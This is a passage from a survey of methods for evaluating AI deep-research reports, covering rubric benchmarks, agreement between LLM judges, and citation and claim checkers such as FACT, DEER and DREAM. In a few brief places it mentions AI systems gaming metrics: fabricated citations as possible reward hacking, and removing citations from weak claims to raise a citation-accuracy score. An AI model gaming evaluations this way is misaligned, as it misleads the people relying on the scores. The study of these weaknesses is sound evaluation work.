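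Part of the improvement is automatic, though. If a person chooses "partially satisfied" and the judge chooses "not satisfied", merging the two verdicts removes the disagreement, and merging can never create a new one. Random guessing also gets a higher macro-F1 with fewer verdicts, about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three if all verdicts are equally common. The best ResearchRubrics figures are 0.760 for binary grading and 0.567 for three verdicts. Rescaling them so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives 0.52 and 0.35, so binary grading is still ahead, but by less.

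Macro-F1 also treats all mistakes alike, whereas confusing "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" changes a report's score by only half the criterion's weight. Ternary grading could therefore produce total scores closer to human graders' totals even though its individual verdicts match theirs less often. Sharma and colleagues do not report that comparison, but they show that both grading methods rank the three systems in the same order.

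Agreement is higher in DRBench Pro, probably because its criteria are narrower. Most concern whether a report states a particular fact, such as that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the "roguelike" genre its name. In ResearchRubrics, after adjusting for the number of criteria of each kind, judges and people tended to disagree most about references and synthesis. It is harder to judge whether a report has drawn several studies together well than whether it states a fact.

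### Adding examples and detail to criteria

Many ResearchRubrics criteria include examples in brackets. For instance, the criterion about regulation lists several American laws. To measure how much these examples help, Sharma and colleagues had a model delete them without changing the rest of the wording. In a second experiment, a model rewrote each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with added examples, definitions and "any information that may be missing". The results below are for binary grading and match those the paper lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge.

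| Reports from | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Examples raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points under binary grading and by 2.5 to 3.6 points under ternary grading. The paper's text gives 3–4% for binary and 2–3% for ternary, which does not match its table. The improvement is modest but consistent, and examples take little effort to write.

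The model's expansions of the criteria lowered macro-F1 by 19 to 22 points under binary grading and by 15 to 19 under ternary grading. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis, and conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. The instructions to the model make such a shift likely, since a criterion with 100 words of added requirements is harder to satisfy than the original. The annotators seem to have graded against the original wording, in which case they and the judge were applying different criteria.

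The experiment is therefore good evidence against letting a model elaborate finished criteria, but it provides little evidence about criteria that a model writes from scratch, as in RACE. A fair comparison would have people and a model write separate rubrics for the same questions, then test which rubric's scores better match specialists' opinions of the reports.

### Coverage in DRBench Pro

Agreement on individual verdicts shows that a judge can apply a rubric, but the rubric's total score could still be a poor measure of a report's quality. Sharma and colleagues did not compare their total scores with people's overall ratings of the reports. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for DRBench Pro, where a model writes the criteria and the arrangement of the criteria determines their weights.

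Huang and colleagues start with a Wikipedia article, such as the one on roguelike games, and have Claude Opus 4.8 build a tree by selecting links from it, three levels deep. Each test case uses ten of the branches that start at the original article. The model writes a research question about the broad themes of those branches and one criterion for each link. The benchmark has 144 cases and 44,102 criteria, about 306 per case. The systems under test see only the question.

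Huang and colleagues compute two coverage scores from the binary verdicts, working from the tips of the tree towards its root. For a criterion with verdict *x* (1 or 0) and nothing below it, breadth *B* and depth *D* both equal *x*. For any other criterion,

*B* = 0.6*x* + 0.4*b*

*D* = 0.25*x* + 0.75*d*(0.75 + 0.25*x*).

Here *b* is the average breadth of the criteria directly below, and *d* is a weighted average of their depths. The deepest has weight 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. If a report misses a link in the middle of a chain, the last bracket in the formula for *D* reduces the credit for everything further along by a quarter.

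The paper includes a report by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research on the origins of roguelikes, with the verdicts on 12 of its criteria. Six of these criteria form a small branch and mention permadeath, the rule that a dead character stays dead, and save scumming, the trick of restoring an old save file to get around that rule.

| Criterion | Met | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue* is the forerunner and namesake of the genre | Yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
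| – *Rogue* has permadeath | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| – – Players evade permadeath by save scumming | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| – – Tabletop games also use permadeath | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| – *Rogue* inspired the game *Hack* | Yes | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| – – Developers adapted *Hack* for other platforms | No | 0 | 0 |

If the branch contained only these six criteria, its breadth would be 0.92 and its depth 0.81. If the report had missed the first criterion and its other results had stayed the same, breadth would have fallen to 0.32 and depth to 0.42, while the share of criteria met would have fallen only from 83% to 67%.

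A report's breadth is the average over its ten branches. Its depth uses the same declining weights as before, so the best branch accounts for about half of it. Overall coverage is the geometric mean, √(*BD*), which is low if either score is low. Reports with similar overall scores can differ widely in breadth and depth. On a question about the British television producer Lew Grade, for example, Perplexity's deep research product scored 38.8% overall and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 40.3%, but Perplexity had 27.3% breadth and 55.2% depth, while Grok had 54.5% breadth and 29.8% depth.

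To test these scores, three experts rated 72 reports, six on each of 12 questions, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Kendall's tau-b between the coverage scores and the average ratings, computed within each question, was 0.70 for breadth, 0.73 for depth and 0.75 for overall quality. For the plain share of criteria met, it was 0.51 for overall quality. If ties are rare, the coverage scores agree with the experts on which report is better overall in about 88% of the 180 pairs of reports on the same question, and the plain share agrees in about 75%, a difference of about 22 pairs.

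Weighting matters a great deal in DRBench Pro, although removing the weights from RACE changed almost nothing. Four-fifths of the DRBench Pro criteria are three links away from the subject of the question, so a plain count consists mostly of these. The breadth score instead gives about 60% of the weight to the ten criteria closest to the subject. Weights make more difference when a rubric mixes a few central points with hundreds of marginal ones. The people who wrote the roughly 26 criteria per question for ResearchRubrics had already left out most of the marginal ones.

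The top score on the benchmark is 57.0%, for Claude Opus 5. A good report can score well below 100% because it can leave out details the criteria ask for. For example, a historian could explain very well how the roguelike genre arose around 1980 without mentioning save scumming. Claude's lead may be partly because a Claude model built the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, Claude Opus 5 still came first among four systems, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

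Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of report length by having seven models answer 24 of the questions again with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max went from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its overall coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4 31B went from 643 words to 1,035, and its coverage rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. But Qwen3.7 Plus wrote about 285 more words than before and lost 2.4 points. Length seems to help when a report uses it for relevant facts, but it is far from sufficient. In the main results, Perplexity's deep research reports averaged 8,987 words and scored 46.1%, while Grok 4.5 scored 51.0% with 1,732 words.

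### Merits and errors outside the rubric

A rubric's score can reflect only what its writers anticipated. Suppose a report on the heat-wave question shows that the city's cooling centres close at six in the evening, while the temperature in older flats peaks at nine. This could be the report's most useful finding, but it would add nothing to the score if no criterion covered opening hours. A broader criterion, such as "identifies weaknesses in the city's current plan", would give credit for it, but broad criteria leave more to the judge's discretion, so verdicts are likely to be less consistent. Specialists would anticipate more of these points than the ResearchRubrics contributors could, though no one would anticipate them all.

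Criteria can miss errors in the same way. Negative criteria cover only the mistakes that their writers expected, and DRBench Pro has no negative criteria, so a false statement there lowers a report's score only if it causes a criterion to fail. The ResearchRubrics judge is also instructed to rely only on what the report contains. If a criterion requires the number of deaths in the last heat wave, an invented number may satisfy it. Including the correct number in the criterion would prevent this, but it would make the criterion a small reference answer, and someone would have to research every such fact.

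Contradictions between sections are even harder to catch. One section of a report might say that most of the victims were elderly people living alone and recommend daily phone calls, while another says that most were outdoor workers and recommends rest breaks. Either passage could satisfy the criterion "identifies the residents most at risk". The judge grades one criterion at a time, so nothing prompts it to compare the two. In a related check of 500 reports, Huang and colleagues used a model to find the sentences that satisfied two or three linked criteria in a row. In 87% to 88% of cases, the sentences were in the same main section. This suggests that related facts usually appear together, but they did not test whether the sentences were consistent.

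Writers could add a negative criterion for internal contradictions. But even at the maximum weight of −5, it would lower a report's score by only about six percentage points if the rubric's positive weights add up to 80, however badly the contradiction undermined the advice to the city.

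## Financial reports, reusable criteria and agreement between judges

Writing criteria by hand took the ResearchRubrics contributors about 28 hours per question. Two financial benchmarks from 2026, built by overlapping teams at the Chinese companies StepFun and FinStep, are meant to avoid that work. RubricAtlas takes its criteria from reports that human analysts have already published, and reuses them for every question of the same type. FinResearchBench II has language models propose criteria for each question, then discards those that a panel of judges can't apply consistently.

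### Requirements mined from analysts' reports

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, started with 3,079 Chinese reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026. They sorted the reports into 99 research types, with a median of 30 reports per type. Each type combines an industry with a kind of question, such as how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth.

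A language model first lists the questions that each report addresses, then matches them across reports of the same type. One analyst may ask how much a gas field's resources help its owner, and another may ask how a sales network keeps a different company stable. The model treats both as instances of a general question: what can the company demonstrably do better than its peers, and is that lead likely to last? A second model checks the matches. Questions with fewer than three supporting reports are usually removed, and the median question comes from 14 reports by 9 institutions.

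The model then breaks down the passages that answer each question, removes company names and dates, and turns the rest into required results with yes-or-no checkpoints. The finished atlas has 921 questions, 2,784 required results and 8,160 checkpoints.

Of the 21 reports in its type, 14 support the question about a producer's advantages. A full answer names capabilities with metrics that a reader can check, compares them with those of named competitors, and explains what could sustain or erode the advantage. The comparison has one checkpoint for naming the competitors and another for giving comparable metrics. If the report uses an industry average instead, a negative criterion sets the score for the whole comparison to zero.

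Suppose a report meets every checkpoint on capabilities, scores 0 on comparison because it compares the firm only with an industry average, and meets half the checkpoints on whether the advantage can last. Its score for the question is (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.5. The report's total is a weighted average over all the questions for its type, and questions that only a minority of the analysts address count double.

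Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of support measures how often a criterion recurs, not how important it is. If they drew criteria from 30 cities' heat-wave plans in the same way, a check on whether cooling centres stay open when homes are hottest would probably have to appear in at least three plans to be included, however useful it was.

### Tests of RubricAtlas

A typical report covers only 54% of the questions for its type, while three reports together cover 79% and ten cover 96%. This matters for benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench II, which draws each task's criteria from one expert report. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that a single source report covered, the average score rose by 10.5 points. The ranking of ten research agents on those questions had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the full ranking, compared with 0.81 for random sets of equal size. A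 rubric taken from one expert report therefore depends a good deal on what that expert chose to analyse.

Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, gave the same verdict on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce. The judges answered "yes" 56% and 48% of the time, so unrelated verdicts at those rates would match on about 49.8% of checkpoints, and

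κ = (0.854 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.71.

The judges' rankings of the agents had a tau of 0.87, although GPT-6 Luna's scores were 8 points lower on average. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with both, but its lead over GLM-5.3 was within the margin of error.

The scores also depend on content. Deleting the passages that answered a question lowered its average score from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, while scores for questions that shared no deleted text barely changed. Adding 40% more text on an irrelevant subject did not detectably raise scores, though a test on 30 reports could have missed a gain of up to about three points.

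There is much less human evidence. The first author, a graduate student in finance who helped design the framework, graded 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' verdicts. The author agreed 91% of the time when both judges had answered "yes", but only 78% of the time when both had answered "no". The author also compared 20 pairs of reports and had a preference in 13 of them. The completeness score favoured the same report in eight of the 13, which is little better than chance.

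Checkpoints measure whether an analysis is present but not whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues also tested ten general rules for detecting flawed arguments, such as overstated causal claims, but left them out of the score because the judges agreed too little (median kappa 0.16). Even on the rule with the most agreement, about whether a reader can check the key calculations, one judge flagged 3,030 questions and the other 1,194, with only 898 flagged by both.

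### Criteria filtered by a panel of judges

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 104 questions that people had put to a financial research service, such as why a company's net profit had fallen. Ten commercial systems each produced a report on every question. Language models read the reports and proposed yes-or-no criteria, about 139 per question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro then graded every report on every criterion for its question.

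| Stage | Criteria left | Share of candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,450 | 100 |
| The three judges agree on all ten reports | 3,687 | 25.5 |
| At least one report passes and at least one fails | 2,600 | 18.0 |

The last step removed 1,087 criteria, including 1,056 that every report had satisfied. This left the ranking unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 26 to 36 percentage points. On the final set, Kimi satisfied 58.6% of the criteria and Perplexity 22.2%.

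This step keeps a criterion if some reports meet it and others don't, so it can keep one about a trivial feature that doesn't separate good reports from bad. Models propose the criteria after reading the ten systems' reports, so they are unlikely to propose one for an analysis that every system missed. The last step would remove such a criterion anyway, because no report would meet it. RubricAtlas can include an analysis that the systems missed if enough human analysts perform it.

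Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. The criteria are therefore a sound basis for ranking reports only to the extent that agreement among judges indicates correctness.

### Agreement as a stand-in for correctness

To validate the panel, three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, graded the same 4,052 items as the three models. Each item consisted of one criterion and one report.

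| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
| Models split | 245 | 371 | 616 |

These results give reasonable support for using agreement. When the analysts and the models were each unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict on 2,829 of 2,867 items, or 98.67%. The analysts also split on 60% of the items that divided the models, compared with 17% of the others. When the models disagree, experts often would too, and a criterion that competent graders can't apply consistently is a poor measure of report quality.

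In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the criteria that judges applied inconsistently. On JudgmentBench, this raised kappa with the benchmark's human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Removing criteria doesn't improve any single verdict, so the rise shows that the judges were more reliable on the criteria that remained.

The 98.67% figure leaves out the 569 items on which the models were unanimous and the analysts were not, so it is less impressive than it looks. Unanimous analysts confirmed the models' verdict on 82% of all the items where the models agreed. The analysts were also grading whether a report met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric.

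The 245 items on which only the models split point to a drawback of filtering, because all three analysts could apply the criterion and reach the same verdict. These items are just 8% of those on which the analysts were unanimous, but a split on any one of ten reports removes a criterion. If the models' splits were independent, a criterion on which the analysts always agreed would be kept only about 44% of the time (0.92¹⁰). In practice, splits probably cluster on difficult criteria, so more criteria would be kept, but the ones lost would tend to be those that need expertise.

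Chen, Sun and colleagues make a similar calculation and point out that the losses grow as more systems join the benchmark. Instead of requiring strict unanimity, they give each criterion a score of (1 + *a*) / (2 + *n*), where *a* is the number of reports on which all the judges agree and *n* is the total number of reports. If the judges all agree on nine reports out of ten, the criterion scores 0.83 and can stay if the threshold is lower than that.

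Criteria about insight are probably among the more vulnerable to a unanimity filter. When Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of insight criteria and 6.9% of criteria about following instructions. That difference is modest, but probably few of the RubricAtlas rules about flawed arguments would pass the filter. Low agreement may also reflect legitimate differences of opinion. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that adding domain knowledge to criteria raised agreement between judges in education and academic writing but lowered it in more subjective fields.

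A separate objection is that judges may agree because they make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

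Even a judge with a different design may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that language-model judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by a classifier-like judge that returns only probabilities, against about 50% expected by chance. Luan and colleagues removed each of their three judges in turn and got almost the same ranking every time, so no single judge determines the result. However, an error common to all three would remain whichever one they removed.

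Whether judges that agree with one another also agree with people seems to depend on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% of the level among people. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, it was 88%. Agreement between judges is therefore better evidence that a report names a company's competitors than that it explains the company's prospects well.

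Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making judges agree also makes them more accurate. A model without access to human labels rewrote the rubric clauses on which five judges had disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two judges. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced little of this gain, so choosing the contested ones mattered. Yet the judges' tau with expert ratings changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance. Summaries are much shorter than research reports, but the experiment shows that judges can become more consistent with each other without getting closer to experts.

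### Screening judges without human labels

Evaluators who have no human labels can still rule out some bad judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of checks and tries them on short coaching answers for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 answers from two small models on seven qualities, including correctness and safety. Three judges could run on local hardware, and the other two were the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

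The simplest check is whether the raw scores are usable. One local judge, Qwen3.8-27B, returned values outside the permitted scale 8% of the time. In four of the six test conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions, so those scores could not distinguish between answers.

Another check uses answers with obvious faults. In 35 cases, a model had kept writing until it reached the length limit, usually adding repeated or unrelated text after its advice. All five judges gave these answers lower marks for following instructions, but the local judge Granite-4.2-30B barely lowered its relevance score, from 0.99 to 0.98. In both this check and the deletion test in RubricAtlas, evaluators know which way the score should move without asking an expert.

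The remaining checks compare judges with one another. On six of the seven qualities, two of the three local judges agreed with the commercial judges' rankings about as closely as the commercial judges agreed with each other. On safety, however, the two commercial judges' rankings had a correlation of only 0.34, so a local judge could match that level and still be a poor guide. DeShong and colleagues also found no clear sign that judges favoured models from their own family. That test compares each judge with one from another family, so it would miss a preference that both shared.

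The last comparison tests whether the choice between the two answering models depends on the judge. One model had the better average in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and quality, but the difference was not consistent enough on any quality to meet the study's rule. Some of its lead came from the other model's answers being too long.

None of these checks can show which side is right when one judge disagrees with all the others. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 of 400 answers for invented claims when no other judge did. It may have been too strict, or it may have caught errors that the other four missed, and a filter based on agreement would discard the flags either way. DeShong and colleagues plan an expert review that will include these answers.

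## Citation and claim checks in FACT, DEER and DREAM

When there is no reference answer, checking a report's claims against sources gives a partial measure of truth. Looking up a claim might settle whether the report invented it, which comparing judges with one another cannot do. But many recommendations have no source that could confirm them, and checking what a report contains does not reveal what it leaves out.

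Such checks can concern four properties. Suppose a report on the heat-wave question gives last summer's death toll as 41 and links to a bulletin from the city's health department. The citation exists if the link leads to a real bulletin. It supports the claim if the bulletin gives the toll as 41. The source is right if 41 is the true number, and wrong if the department later revised its count to 63. The report is complete if it also covers other important facts, such as that the deaths were concentrated in two districts.

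Requesting a citation's link doesn't reliably show whether the cited work exists, because a real work may be behind a paywall, and a page that loads may not be the work that the report names. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish works that don't exist from works it couldn't reach. A language model with web search then re-examined 31,980 doubtful citations. Even better models may be unable to reach some works. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that the official system for American federal court records charges by the page, and that free collections of judgments are incomplete.

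False alarms also matter when fabrications are rare. Suppose a set of 1,000 citations contains 10 fabrications, and a checker catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the real citations. Only nine of its roughly 59 flags are correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) concludes that using language models for verification is worthwhile mainly where fabrications are common or where a person reviews the flags. Rule-based tools cost roughly a hundredth as much.

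### FACT and its two numbers

FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) is the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, by Du and colleagues. A language model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, first lists the statements in a report with the web address cited for each. If several statements cite the same address for the same fact, the model keeps only one. A web service then fetches the text of each page, and the model decides whether that text gives enough evidence for the statement.

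In FACT, citation accuracy means citation precision computed over these statement-address pairs. Effective citations per task is the average number of supported pairs per report. The table below shows the mid-2025 results. Its last column is an estimate from the other two, on the assumption that the accuracy figure applies to all of a system's pairs together.

| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations per task | Unsupported citations per task |
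|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.44 | 111.21 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 77.96 | 40.79 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 90.24 | 31.26 | 3 |
| Grok | 83.59 | 8.15 | 2 |

Perplexity's citations were more reliable than Gemini's, but a Gemini report contained more than three times as many supported statements. A reader who plans to check every source might prefer Gemini's larger collection, while one who will paste passages straight into a briefing might prefer Perplexity's. If a supported citation earns one point and an unsupported one loses *c* points, Gemini's report scores 111.2 − 25.3*c* and Perplexity's scores 31.3 − 3.4*c*. Gemini scores higher when *c* is below about 3.6. Any single score has to assume a value for *c*, and the right value depends on the reader.

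Both measures also treat all statements alike, so a passing remark about the city's population counts as much as the finding that supports the report's advice. A fact cited to three different pages counts three times, because the duplicate check only compares statements that cite the same URL. Statements without a citation don't count at all, so a system could raise its citation accuracy by removing the citations from its least supported claims.

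### How capable a citation verifier must be

FACT's numbers depend on which model judges whether sources support claims. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC tested eight models as judges. They generated a long report on 25 topics and introduced errors into about 60% of its claims, which gave them 624 claim-citation pairs. For each pair, a judge decided whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions in all. One altered claim, for example, describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but does not support the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

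Six models proposed labels. A human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. The table gives each judge's F1 for the verdict "passes", its kappa with these final labels, and its cost relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
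| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

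Paying 49 times as much for a judge brought no clear improvement. On support, the confidence intervals of all eight F1 scores overlap. On relevance, one of the cheapest judges did best and one of the most expensive did worst. The relevance F1 scores look better than they are, though, because 79.3% of the sources were relevant. A judge that passed every source would score 0.885, which is higher than six of the eight judges scored. Kappa is a safer measure because such a judge would score zero.

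GPT-5-mini, which led on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led on support, were also among the six models that proposed the labels. On the decisions the human reviewer had to settle, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus fell to 0.672 on support and GPT-5.4-mini came first with 0.780.

Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. Only 115 of the 624 citations support their claims. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 54 of these and accepted about 12 of the 509 bad citations, a figure calculated from its published scores. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 21 good citations and accepted about 71 bad ones. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges fail on support mainly by rejecting good citations. That doesn't hold for every judge, since GPT-5.4-mini and two others accepted more citations than they should have.

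These differences would affect a score like FACT's. For a report with 100 citations, 80 of which support their claims, the error rates above would lead GPT-5.4-mini to put citation accuracy at about 68% and GPT-OSS-120B at about 43%. The real gap may be smaller, because the rates come from a single document full of deliberate errors. Even so, the cheapest adequate judge may need calibration against human labels before its percentages can be taken literally.

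A cited page can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of 14 models by an overlapping team, found that the strongest models' links worked more than 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Models used as judges can also mistake relevance for support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered the page numbers in real legal citations and found that models that missed the change had accepted the citation because its topic matched. Telling the models to check the cited page helped them catch more errors but also led to more false alarms.

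### DEER's fixed items and expert guidance

FACT checks only statements with citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines a wider claim check with a rubric. Its benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 fields. Experts took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers, and rewrote each as a request for a report, leaving out anything that gave the answer away.

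Han and colleagues built a taxonomy of seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions from 80 standards for reports and publications, in fields from medicine to law. Five dimensions concern the quality of the report: whether it fulfils the request, the soundness of its analysis, its structure, its style and its handling of ethical issues. A judge assesses these by scoring 101 rubric items from 1 to 10 (the first version of DEER had 130 items). Unlike the items in RACE or ResearchRubrics, these are the same for every task, so an evaluator can see, for instance, that a system regularly fails to state the limits of its analysis. The claim check provides the scores for the other two dimensions, the sufficiency and integrity of the information.

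Fixed items have to be general. One requires authors to define technical terms, and another requires conclusions to follow from the evidence. A judge may not know enough about the subject to apply them, so experts also wrote guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report must contain. The guidance for a task on value iteration, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions when outcomes are uncertain, has 12 points. They include a proof that the error shrinks by a constant factor at every step and an example in which this fails. The judge is not allowed to give high marks to a report that misses the required points, even if it is otherwise strong. The guidance is therefore a partial reference answer, which the experts could write because each task started from a question with a known solution.

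To test the scores, two experts rated each of 45 reports, three on each of 15 tasks, spending an average of an hour and a half per report. Five judge models then scored the same reports with increasing amounts of help:

| Given to the judge | Pairwise agreement with experts | Pearson correlation with experts | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
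| Five quality dimensions added | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 101 items added | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance added | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.79 | 0.81 | |

Adding the detailed items to the five broad dimensions didn't help until the judges also had the guidance. But guidance without the items reached only 0.76, so the two seem to work best together. The sample has only 45 pairs of reports, so the gain from 0.76 to 0.84 amounts to between three and four pairs for an average judge. The rise in agreement between judges also suggests an improvement, as one would expect if guidance tells them which omissions matter.

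### Tracing uncited claims to earlier citations

Authors don't repeat a citation in every sentence. In an example from Han and colleagues, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, then attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors without citing a source again. DEER's claim checker looks for earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on and checks the claim against the sources they cite. If no earlier sentence supplies a source, the checker classes the claim as unsourced, as with a remark that the panels can withstand a hurricane.

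Only 62.5% of the claims that DEER treats as verifiable have their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing raises the share DEER can check to about 91%. This percentage excludes unsourced claims, which DEER doesn't count as verifiable. Unsourced claims lower a separate evidence coverage score but don't directly affect the "claim factuality" score, which is the share of verifiable claims that the cited sources support. Despite its name, this score doesn't measure whether the sources are correct. DEER does have the model rate each source's reliability, favouring journals and official statistics over blogs, but a reliable source, such as a health department's bulletin, can still be out of date.

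The evidence for the checker's accuracy is mixed. People labelled 82 claims in one sample as supported and five as unsupported. The chosen configuration was right on 77% of them, whereas labelling every claim "supported" would have been right on 94%. At least 15 of its 20 errors must have been rejections of supported claims, since only five claims were unsupported. On a second set, which included claims altered to make them false, its accuracy was 88.5%. The checker therefore seems better at catching false statements than at recognising true ones, much like the stricter judges in the PwC study.

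Still, the claim check measures something that the quality scores do not. GPT-5.2 without web search beat OpenAI's deep research product on all five quality dimensions, but it scored only 2.1 out of 10 for the integrity of its information, while the deep research product scored 7.0.

### DREAM and false claims with good citations

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026) uses the term "Mirage of Synthesis" for reports whose fluent prose and matching citations hide errors of fact or reasoning. A judge without tools has only the report, any cited pages it receives and what it learned in training. If the report and the bulletin both give 41 deaths, and the toll was revised to 63 after the judge's training, the judge has no evidence of a mistake. *DREAM* proposes that an evaluator should have roughly the same abilities as the system it evaluates, including search.

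In DREAM, an agent researches the question before scoring starts. It turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions. A report's key-information coverage is the share of these questions that it satisfies. The agent also writes harder questions about the reasoning, each with a plan for checking the report's argument against outside evidence. A second agent carries out these plans and scores the quality of the reasoning.

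A separate procedure measures factuality without relying on the report's citations. A model picks out the 30 most important claims and writes neutral search queries for each. To check a claim that inflation fell to 2%, it would search for the current inflation rate, since a query containing the figure might return only pages that repeat it. The model then collects evidence for and against the claim and labels it supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If *S*, *P* and *C* are the numbers of claims with the first three labels,

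factuality = (*S* + 0.5*P*) / (*S* + *P* + *C*).

Unverifiable claims drop out of the formula. A report with six supported claims and 24 that nobody could verify would score 100%.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the effect of stale information with 20 questions about recent events. For each question, an agent wrote one report with information up to December 2025, one with search results cut off at the start of 2025, and one with search results cut off at the start of 2024.

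| Measure | Current report | Cut-off January 2025 | Cut-off January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| DREAM key-information coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

One question was about the deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business. One RACE criterion was whether the report gave the deadline and explained possible extensions, which a report with an old date could satisfy. DREAM checked whether the report gave the deadline as 23 January 2026. RACE's compressed scale makes the contrast look larger than it is. One odd case, in which RACE scored the outdated reports on an American bitcoin reserve much higher, also raises its average for January 2025. Even without that case, RACE's comprehensiveness score would have fallen by less than two points.

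A test of reasoning used ten pairs of reports, each with one sound report and one with planted flaws such as circular arguments and selective evidence. The flaws lowered DREAM's reasoning score by about 40% on average and RACE's by about 9%, and RACE scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones they were paired with.

The most direct test of FACT used 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim backed by a good source and a false claim backed by a source that agreed with it. For example, a 2019 study supports the false claim that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, but current data put the share below 1%. As false claims replaced true ones, FACT's citation accuracy stayed near 100%, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

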